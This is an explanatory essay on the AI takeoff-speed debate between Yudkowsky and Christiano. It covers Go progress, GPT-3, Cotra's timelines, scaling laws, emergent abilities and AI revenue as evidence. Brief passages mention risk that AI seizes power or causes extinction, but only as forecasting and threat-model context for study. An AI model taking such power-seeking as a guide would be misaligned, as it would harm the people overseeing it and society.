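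Christiano first measured the progress of Go programs in stones, the handicap Go players use to even up a game. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 they were as good as a strong amateur. Four years later, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones better, but about one stone of that came from using more computing power during play, so the gain was close to the trend. AlphaZero then gained about eight more stones. Allowing for its extra computing power, Christiano put it about six years ahead of the trend, and said he would grant it a lead of about five years over the nearest competition.

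Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He wondered whether people had picked that unit in hindsight because it made the past look predictable, and what the history of chess programs would look like measured in pawn handicaps. The obvious measure was Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. A player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four.

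Christiano explained that by "a stone" he meant a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points, but redoing the calculation in Elo gave a larger jump.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's lead over the 2012 programs | about 3,200 Elo |
| Earlier rate of progress | about 200 Elo a year |
| Progress at the earlier rate | 16 years |
| Time elapsed | 5 years |
| Ahead of schedule | 11 years |

He subtracted at least two years to account for better hardware during play. He also thought 3,200 points was too many, because a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. A true lead of 3,200 points would mean odds of a hundred million to one, which nobody can check by playing games. This left seven to nine years, but his final best guess was ten, which he admitted was a lot bigger than five. Ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump.

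Christiano could answer the charge of hindsight by saying that the graph of Go programs he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. It was harder to defend choosing, after the event, which version to compare and how much to subtract for hardware, and his estimate doubled during one conversation. Yudkowsky's record on Go was no better. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he said he had not disagreed with them at the time. His surprise at AlphaGo is some evidence that AI is hard to predict, but not that he could predict it.

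Christiano accepted that progress in Go had jumped, and attributed the jump to how little people had invested in Go before. A large laboratory that enters a field led by individual programmers can make several years' progress at once. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, where nobody could make such a leap cheaply. He therefore expected jumps to shrink as a field grows.

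He gave figures for machine translation, one of the more crowded fields. He would be surprised if somebody matched the best existing system with a tenth of the training compute. Within a few years, he said, even a fourfold gain from one clever idea would surprise him very much. He expected the largest plausible gain in any field to fall below twofold by the time AI could transform the world through that field.

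Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, in 2017. Christiano read its translation results as a hundredfold saving in computing power for English to German and about a tenfold saving for English to French. He said the size of these savings surprised him and counted against his view. Yudkowsky expected more savings that large. This was probably the disagreement between them that others could check soonest, at least where developers publish how much computing power they used.

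Christiano's faith in competition misled him in at least one case. He thought Nvidia was selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make. He expected rivals to soon reduce this markup and Nvidia's shares to lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI, but Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world.

### GPT-3 and the missing core

In September 2021, more than a year after GPT-3's release, Yudkowsky said the model had "very few applications because it is not quite right and not quite complete". He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which is worth almost nothing. He also had a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, though he said he didn't know how to measure it. OpenAI built its first three GPT models in the later period.

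Christiano was not especially impressed by GPT-3 either, calling it "really dumb" and noting that a hundredfold increase in spending is a lot of money. But he did not think it was missing a core of generality, and he expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level as developers added layers and perhaps changed what they trained the models to do. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had learned many shallow patterns, and that adding layers would not be enough to reach AGI, which would take at least one more big insight and perhaps as many as four.

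Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as evidence for his side against Hanson, who he thought had left no room for a single system so general. He said he had been wrong about the years from 2015 to 2020, which had turned out more extreme than he expected, in the direction away from Hanson. This was a fair point about generality, but it did not help his case against Christiano. Christiano was describing something close to GPT-3, a model that got better in proportion to its size and that nobody could yet do much with.

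*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports an exchange about whether GPT-3 was on trend. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a standard set of text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the trend had continued when almost everyone expected it to stop, and that nobody could have used it to tell when a model would become useful, since a model scoring 0.9 might be useless and one scoring 0.8 valuable. Both were right, because the trend predicted the next model's score well but its abilities poorly.

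### Looking for a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. He was tired of hearing that events kept surprising people like him, and said that anyone claiming this had to state their expectations in advance. Yudkowsky found it hard to name a quantity, because he too would extrapolate the trend for anything with a few years of data. He expected some trends to start rising faster, but he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be one of them. He was more willing to predict that AI would take less and less time to go from competent at a task to better than the best people.

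They did get some forecasts on record, including about Codex, OpenAI's newly released programming model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would give at most $320 million after five doublings. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

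Christiano and Yudkowsky also differed on spending. Christiano thought that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips and data centres, might cost around $10 trillion. Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would fit Christiano's view slightly better than his own. Spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times more probable on Christiano's view than on Yudkowsky's (a Bayes factor of 20). Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would then be about 95% confident in Christiano's.

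Yudkowsky also wanted a result that would support his view before the end. He suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, before AI had raised world economic growth by much. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of this happening before growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and said it would not surprise him greatly. He would be more worried by an AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in it stayed small, or by one that could run automated factories but had little effect on the economy.

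A few months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. On the economic test, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano a 69% chance of being right, about four points lower than before the debate. In a small reader survey, where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 with Yudkowsky, the median rose from 5 to 7. Yudkowsky persuaded some people without making a forecast that could be proved wrong in the next few years.

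### Cotra's 2050

Little of this debate concerned dates. The best-known estimate of when transformative AI would arrive was Cotra's, from 2020, which gave a median of about 2050. Transformative AI meant AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used several comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation an AI might need to run and to train. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that computation, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.

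Suppose, in round numbers, that in 2020 training such an AI would take a trillion times more computation than anyone could buy. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the price of computation halves over the same period, and budgets double every two years. Together these halve the gap 1.3 times a year. A trillion is about forty doublings, so the gap closes after 31 years, in 2051. A discovery that cut the requirement tenfold would bring that date forward by about two and a half years, and a thousandfold cut would bring it forward by nearly eight.

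Yudkowsky attacked the method in a December 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works" in the title. He argued that AI would not use computation the way a brain does, so the brain's consumption is very weak evidence of how much AI needs. He also argued that the requirement depends on what researchers know, and that a new discovery could make the calculation irrelevant. He observed that AGI forecasts tend to fall about thirty years ahead, as this one did. He declined to give his own date but acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

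Yudkowsky and Christiano had already had this argument about Hans Moravec, a roboticist who extrapolated the falling price of computing in a 1988 book. Moravec expected a machine with the power of a human brain to cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about everything he inferred from it, because he left out the algorithms. Christiano read the book as predicting human-level AI in around 2030, which would make Moravec one of the best forecasters of his time. Yudkowsky replied that people were picking the later date because it now looked better.

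Yudkowsky's critique is strong against using the brain to measure what AI needs. It is weaker against the rest of Cotra's method, because she was right that growing budgets and falling prices would bring AI closer, and developers did go on to pay for much larger training runs. Doubts about an estimate also don't show whether it is too early or too late. Yudkowsky relied on his own sense that AGI was nearer than Cotra estimated, and he gave no calculation for it. The question of who had been right about 2050 was still contentious in 2025.

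### Soon and without a leap

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, held a position that neither side of the chat-room debate represented. In August 2021, a month before that debate, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast written as a history of the next five years. He described the 2022 he thought most plausible, took it as given, and went on to 2023. His median date for AGI was around 2029, but his story includes nothing like a basement project suddenly overtaking the world.

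In his forecast for 2022, companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun to talk to but unreliable. In 2023 the models are bigger, the hype is enormous, and revenue recovers the cost of training within a year or so, although most of the new applications don't work properly yet. Progress then comes mainly from refining the models. AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

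Seen from 2026, he got the order of events largely right but expected several of them too late. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That same month, Meta announced a program that played Diplomacy at a strong human level, three years earlier than he had predicted, and people were relying on AI assistants well before 2026. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories, which has not clearly happened. His mostly correct guesses over five years are impressive, but they stop short of AGI, so they support his view of the path to AGI without testing his view of the takeoff.

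His position shows that someone in 2021 could expect AGI soon without expecting a leap. It is harder to reconcile with Christiano's economic test, since a complete four-year doubling before AGI in 2029 would have had to begin by 2025.

| | Date | Smoothness | Effect before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Cotra | Median of about 2050 for transformative AI (Cotra); Christiano's test has no date | Steady, with jumps that shrink as investment grows | World output doubles within four years; spending on AI reaches trillions of dollars |
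| Yudkowsky | No stated date; his behaviour implied a median well before 2050 | More large and unpredictable jumps, then a threshold | Some profitable products, but output stays near its trend until the end |
| Kokotajlo | Median of about 2029 for AGI | Steady scaling and refinement, at least to 2026 | Large revenue, heavy investment and widespread chatbots, then useful assistants by 2026 |

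## 2022 to 2023: timelines shorten while scaling proves predictable

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and many AI forecasters shortened their timelines. The clearest measurement comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

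The leading proponents of fast takeoff left no comparable record. MIRI's staff had already shortened their timelines in 2017, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom appear never to have published a median forecast of their own. It is therefore impossible to tell whether ChatGPT shortened their timelines, or by how much.

### Who moved, and when

MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that its senior staff had come to think shorter AGI timelines were more likely. Its researchers did not agree on a date. As a group, they still saw a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, but they gave "moderately higher" odds to its arriving before then than they had a year or two earlier. MIRI did not publish the underlying numbers.

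Part of the reason was that AI was attracting more money and talent, and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory were openly aiming for AGI. AlphaGo also impressed MIRI's staff. Within a few months, it went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, using fairly general algorithms and a lot of computing power. MIRI's staff didn't consider it a conceptual advance, but they concluded that existing techniques ran into surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up, and they lowered their estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed. Many other people drew the same lesson from language models five years later.

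MIRI also acted on the revision. It gave more weight to scenarios in which AGI resembles present-day machine learning, and it kept its new exploratory research private, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated the risk that AI would seize power by 2070. Soares's reply, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), put the chance that developers would be able to build and afford the relevant kind of AI by 2070 at around 85%. This kind of AI can outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science and strategy, and can make plans based on an understanding of the world. Soares gave no median, but an 85% chance by 2070 fits a median of about 2039 if the chance is the same in each year that such AI is not yet feasible, or about 2050 if the 85% is spread evenly over the period.

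He reasoned that fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Computers could now do nearly all of those things, he argued, and sceptics had trouble naming new obstacles. He had also tried to adjust his expectations so that progress would be faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, and as a result he expected a lot of progress. He wrote that he would not have been all that shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of AGI, and that such news might be ten or twenty years away but could also be two.

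Carlsmith asked whether Soares would have said in advance that image recognition and Go had to come before AGI. If not, it was hard to know what AI's success at them showed. He also gave the example of brain emulation, where fifty years of impressive neuroscience might still have got us less than halfway. Soares did name two abilities he expected only at the end, really good programming and theorem proving, which he thought were "a hair's breadth" from full AGI. AI has since become much better at both, so either AGI is now close or he was wrong about the order, although he did say that "bad" versions of these abilities did not count.

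Yudkowsky's statements are harder to turn into dates. In December 2021 he acknowledged that his behaviour implied a median date for AGI well before 2050. A year later, two days after ChatGPT came out, he tweeted that he wanted to temper the latest hype. He guessed that nobody would get AGI just by scaling ChatGPT, and that it would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving a child that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing the child live to kindergarten.

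That child would start kindergarten in 2028 or 2029. A commenter on Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* read "a fair chance" generously as 50% and got a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. The median would be later if "fair" meant 70% and earlier if it meant 30%. The date is also for extinction, which could come some time after AGI. The tweet is poor evidence that ChatGPT shortened Yudkowsky's timeline, because he wrote it to calm people who thought AGI had come closer.

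His other remarks are vaguer. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he described the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not get the chance to grow up. A six-year-old in 2023 would turn eighteen in 2035. He had also bet on the prediction site Manifold, at odds of up to 40%, that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. One reader estimated from all this that his median was 2029. Yudkowsky did not give that figure himself, and the bet is an odd guide to his beliefs because he could not collect if he won. He came closer to a forecast in February 2024, when he told *The Guardian* that if forced to give probabilities, he would say humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50 years". He added that it could be two years or ten.

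In the 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky still summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that if he had to pick a direction, he would say her timelines were too long. He compared trading timelines to trading astrological signs. The commenter objected that the tweet and the bet with Caplan implied a forecast of 2028 to 2030. Yudkowsky is entitled to refuse to give a number, but without one, neither he nor his critics can show how far his view moved.

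In his 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he wrote that if AGI came in 2040, developers would build it in a way that nobody yet knew, but if it came in 2025, some researchers might already know how. By this reasoning, evidence that known methods go further than expected ought to shorten timelines. His tweet suggests that after ChatGPT he was still not convinced that they went far enough.

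Bostrom had no starting figure either, since *Superintelligence* reports the experts' median but not one of his own.

Some people who expected gradual progress published numerical revisions to their timelines. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her reasons included continued progress from scaling and a lower bar for what counted as transformative, since automating AI research might be enough. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2027 by December 2022 and kept it there until early 2025. His change was small partly because he had already expected much of what happened.

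Publication dates can also mislead readers about when people changed their minds. Davidson's report on takeoff came out two months after ChatGPT, but a colleague who worked on it wrote in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the basic model and argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021.

### The scaling law

People inside the laboratories had a reason to find this progress less surprising than the public did. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and found that test loss falls along a simple curve as computing power increases. Later work added a floor to the curve:

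*L(C) = c + a·C^(−b)*

L is the test loss, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The floor, c, is the error that would remain however large the model became, because even a perfect model could not be sure what word follows "Her name was". The constant a sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and b sets how quickly that gap shrinks as C grows.

The gap between the loss and its floor closes slowly as computing power grows. Kaplan and colleagues assumed no floor and found the exponent b to be about 0.05 when developers choose the model's size well. At that value, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

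Suppose three small models have losses of 3.00, 2.59 and 2.26, and each used ten times as much computing power as the one before. The loss fell by 0.41 and then by 0.33, so each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about four-fifths as much as the last. The next two drops should be about 0.26 and 0.21. A developer can therefore forecast a loss of about 1.8 for a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as any so far, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

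The curve holds only for a given way of training. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their Chinchilla model did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter as many parameters and about the same computing power. A discovery like this shifts the whole curve down, and nobody can use the old curve to predict when it will come.

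### OpenAI forecasts GPT-4

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind shortly after it began to train GPT-4. Its researchers fitted the curve to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast was highly accurate.

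OpenAI picked its trend before it had the result, which answers one of Yudkowsky's complaints about trends. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he predicted that people in 2040 would claim that everything since 2020 had been on trend, though nobody could have said in advance which trend they would pick. However, OpenAI was reporting its own success, and it withheld GPT-4's size and the computing power it had used, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

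OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

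Earlier models had done worse on another test as they grew larger. Each question describes a bet and its result, and asks whether taking the bet was a good decision, which it can be even if the bet lost. GPT-4 reversed the trend and got nearly every question right. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

The public saw much less of this progress than OpenAI's staff did. ChatGPT astonished people in November 2022, but its model came from a series that OpenAI had finished training early that year, and the company had finished training GPT-4, the successor, in August. Someone who used GPT-3 in 2020 and next tried ChatGPT would have seen a leap because they had missed the models in between, many of which OpenAI's staff had seen.

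### Why predictable scaling still surprised forecasters

The scaling law gives the loss for a certain amount of computing power. To predict when a model will reach that loss, a forecaster also needs to know when somebody will buy that much computing power. Many people got this badly wrong. According to a commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records on other questions) predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. In April 2023, Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which means OpenAI had already spent the sum predicted for 2030 by 2022.

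Cotra's 2020 report forecast spending much better, predicting billion-dollar training runs by 2025. Even so, her median date for transformative AI was 2050, because she thought it would probably need far more computing power than a billion dollars could buy.

These mistakes explain how AI could arrive earlier than forecast while still following the scaling law. If a developer buys the computing power in 2022 that people expected it to buy in 2030, the loss falls eight years early but still matches the scaling law. Progress is then smooth as computing power increases, but not necessarily over time. In the example above, a developer who goes straight from the smallest model to the largest cuts the loss from 3.00 to 1.8 in one release. Christiano expected competition to prevent most such jumps.

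### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A smooth fall in loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which meant nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

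One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their accuracy rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did not improve in the same way until 68 billion parameters. On a broad exam with four choices per question, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

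If abilities appear this suddenly, developers can learn little from the scaling law about what a larger model will do. They might see nothing alarming in one model and find the next much more dangerous. This would support Yudkowsky's view that smooth trends can hide sudden effects, even if the loss kept following the scaling law.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model to rank the correct choice highest.

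Suppose an answer takes ten steps and, as with the earlier twenty-step jobs, every step has to be right and mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The chance of a mistake at each step halves from one row to the next. A researcher who counted correct steps would see accuracy rise from 60% to nearly 100% in smaller and smaller gains, while one who counted only complete answers would see almost no success at first and then a rapid rise. At 60% accuracy per step, a model would probably get every question wrong on a hundred-question test, and the ability would look absent.

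Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with GPT-3. When they scored its arithmetic by how many digits would have to change to make the answer right, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also gave smaller models many more questions and found that their accuracy had been above chance all along. Finally, they made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsher rule.

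Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact matching could make steady gains look like emergence, and that loss often improved on a task while accuracy was still at chance. But they pointed out that nobody could use this to predict when accuracy would start to rise. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models could never have emergent abilities.

### When only the whole answer counts

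The harsh scoring rule is often the one that matters to users. A tax return with only eight of its ten calculations right is of little use to someone who needs a correct one. The scoring rule explains why the rise in fully correct answers is so sharp, but the rise is still real.

Soares had made the same argument about dangerous abilities in 2021. He wrote that understanding protein folding well enough to get 90% of the way through the reasoning behind a nanomachine does not give anyone a machine with 90% of the effect. He expected an AI's abilities to rise unevenly as the quality of its thinking improved. He said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

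Carlsmith was not convinced by the nanomachine example, because being almost able to build nanomachines might still allow some impressive things. Soares agreed that partial success would be useful but said it "wouldn't let you 90%-save the world". Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more persuasive. He thought it plausible that a tenfold increase in parameters could cross a large gap in the quality of thinking, and that developers might cross it quickly.

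How much sharp rises in ability support the fast-takeoff view depends on the task. Sharp rises on many separate tasks can still add up to the steady growth in usefulness that Christiano expected, unless a single task is so important that it outweighs the others, such as designing a weapon or a better AI. Soares and Yudkowsky were mainly worried about tasks of this kind, and we can't tell from the results on arithmetic and exams how suddenly an AI would become able to do them.

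### Predicting abilities from loss

If the scoring rule were the whole problem, researchers could forecast an ability by predicting a smoother measure and converting the result back to the original score. In the ten-step example, the logarithm of the chance of success is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy per step, so a steady trend in one means a steady trend in the other. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast similarly fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate.

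Performance is harder to predict on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difficulty to the wrong answers. Larger models give the right answer a higher probability, but they may do the same for one of the wrong answers listed. If scaling raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% but that of a wrong one from 15% to 35%, the model will still choose wrongly. Researchers therefore have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change, and the loss on ordinary text is of little help in predicting this.

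In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing data and found that performance on a task scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different set of text, could change the pattern completely. Task performance has therefore been much less predictable than loss. This is a reason not to treat GPT-4's successful forecasts as typical, since a developer can choose to report the tests on which its method worked.

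Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fitted a power law relating the logarithm of accuracy directly to computing power. This extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and then the accuracy, because errors in the first prediction carry over into the second. They tested it on popular benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of training text to model size. Developers of the largest models change more than one thing at a time, so they have less reason to expect the fit to hold.

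Chance may also explain some jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the networks either largely succeeded or largely failed, with few results in between. Making the networks larger steadily raised the proportion that succeeded. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough even though the odds of success had been rising steadily. This matters for the largest language models because developers can rarely afford to train one twice. Even if the odds rose smoothly, a developer could not predict from them whether the next model would succeed.

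Developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The scaling law for predicting text does not cover this stage. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that performance during this stage follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. With a stable method, they could use the early part of a run to forecast its performance at up to 100,000 hours of processor time. But they measured performance on problems similar to those in training, so the result shows that developers can predict progress on a task they have chosen, and is weaker evidence about abilities developers have not thought to test.

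## 2023 onward: revenue before AGI as a test of fast takeoff

Revenue can test fast takeoff without depending on how researchers score a model. In a 2023 post in *paulfchristiano's Shortform* on LessWrong, Christiano argued that it is already evidence against the view. Most people in the debate agree that growth will eventually be explosive, he wrote, so they mainly disagree about how much impact AI will have before then. His test based on world output can't resolve that disagreement early, because on either view AI barely affects total output until near the end. The revenue of general AI systems might resolve it sooner.

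Proponents of slow takeoff expect general AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before it is powerful enough to double world output annually. Those who expect a fast takeoff think it will earn less, but none of them had said how much less. Christiano guessed on their behalf that its highest yearly impact before takeoff would be between $10 million, roughly the work of ten people in a basement, and $10 trillion, just short of slow takeoff.

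### A sixth for every tenfold rise

Christiano spread the fast-takeoff view's probability evenly over the six tenfold steps in annual AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. Under this assumption, a takeoff is as likely to begin when annual AI revenue is between $10 million and $100 million as when it is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Each time revenue climbs a step without a takeoff, the fast-takeoff view loses a sixth of its original probability.

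Christiano estimated that large general models would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up. Fast takeoff had given revenue a 4/6 chance of getting that far, while slow takeoff had made it practically certain. Dividing 1 by 4/6 gives a Bayes factor of 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. At $100 billion revenue has climbed four steps, only 2/6 of the probability is left, and the factor is 3. In general,

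*factor for slow takeoff = 6 ÷ (6 − n)*

where n is the number of tenfold rises from $10 million. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely would be 60% confident in slow takeoff at $1 billion and 75% confident at $100 billion. The factor reaches 6 at $1 trillion and grows without limit as revenue approaches $10 trillion.

As with world output, a lack of revenue before takeoff can count in favour of fast takeoff. Christiano accepted this. If Alice thinks the world will end at noon and Bob thinks it will end at some random moment before noon, every quiet hour makes Bob's view less likely. Another commenter pointed out that the same evidence supports the view that AGI is impossible, since people who hold it didn't expect a takeoff by now either. That is true, so this evidence can only compare fast takeoff with slow takeoff, and can't show that either is coming.

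### From $1 billion to over $100 billion

Christiano thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and that existing models could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further technical progress. Revenue grew faster than he projected, and OpenAI's annualised revenue alone passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026) in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*.

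In August 2026, The Business Times put OpenAI's revenue run rate above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), and Reuters reported that Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models, had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Together they come to about $105 billion, which makes the factor 3.03. In September 2026, Axios gave a higher figure for OpenAI (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), which would bring the total to about $135 billion and the factor to 3.2. But Axios relied on unnamed sources, and its figure implies that OpenAI's revenue grew by as much as three-quarters in about seven weeks.

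These are run rates, which companies usually calculate by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve. A company that takes in $5.4 billion in July has a run rate of about $65 billion, even if it took in far less over the previous year. The figures are unaudited, and neither company has booked that much revenue in a year.

The revenue figures are also incomplete. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI companies' revenue from media reports, counts only what outside customers pay for a company's own models. Its estimates therefore omit any revenue AI adds to Google's search engine, for example, and Microsoft's income from reselling OpenAI's models through its Copilot assistant. The $105 billion covers only two developers. These omissions matter less on a logarithmic scale. If the true figure were half as large, the factor would be 2.6, and if it were twice as large, 3.6.

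Christiano had doubts about revenue as a measure because it counts AI that a company buys from a supplier but not the same AI built for its own use. He thought cost might be a better measure, especially if large technology companies put most of what AI produces back into their own businesses.

### Are language models the right thing to count?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, rejected the test in the same discussion. He thought fast takeoff was probable, by which he meant that runaway growth would start less than two years after people widely knew how AGI algorithms work. But he did not think language models were an early form of AGI, or that any early form existed yet. His views about AGI therefore did not imply any prediction about how much money other software would make beforehand.

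He compared this with the law of conservation of energy. The law helps a physicist predict the total energy released when tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, decays, but not tritium's half-life. It would be silly to claim that the law had implicitly predicted a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust the law less once someone measured the half-life. The physicist would work out the half-life from other knowledge of nuclear physics, and Byrnes would likewise forecast language-model revenue from what the models can do and how large their markets are. He objected that he had never predicted the even spread from $10 million to $10 trillion.

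Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about what comes before takeoff. He argued that if language models transform the world before AGI, takeoff is slow, and he would care much less about whatever Byrnes means by AGI. He concluded that Byrnes must believe systems short of AGI will have less than about $10 trillion of impact.

This is a good answer to the comparison with tritium, because conservation of energy is compatible with any half-life, while high enough revenue before AGI would rule out fast takeoff. But the answer only establishes an upper limit on revenue, and Byrnes was right that Christiano had made up the distribution below it. Christiano granted that the whole update might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, if the other side had put its probability there.

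He also described a version of fast takeoff that makes no prediction about existing systems. Someone might expect AGI very soon, for reasons unrelated to language models, and conclude that other AI won't have time to become important. Another participant held a similar view, arguing that people need time to adapt weaker AI to each use, so if the AGI threshold is close, they won't get far before AI crosses it. Revenue growth has since made this view harder to defend. Revenue rose about a hundredfold in the three years after Christiano wrote. Another hundredfold rise at the same pace would take it past $10 trillion by about 2029, so AGI would have to arrive by then to precede that level of revenue.

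### Where the ceiling might be

Byrnes suggested that language models might become about as important as cars or the internet and then plateau. That would be enormous by ordinary standards, but he thought it would hardly change how people should prepare for AGI. Christiano asked where Byrnes expected the plateau, and what principle would make $1 trillion of impact possible but $10 trillion impossible. He offered to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion to be more generous to fast takeoff.

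Byrnes thought the bottom of the range was wrong too. He noted that the translation industry is worth about $60 billion a year and that tourists were already using a poor machine translator in the 1990s. He argued that it would have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year, so reaching that figure was no evidence for slow takeoff. Christiano answered that it had not been obvious to him that a model trained to imitate people's writing could handle customer support, produce marketing copy or help programmers. Byrnes admitted that he was guessing at what people would have said in the past and hadn't checked.

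The factor depends heavily on which of these ranges one uses.

| Where fast takeoff puts the highest impact before takeoff | Factor at $1 billion | At $100 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
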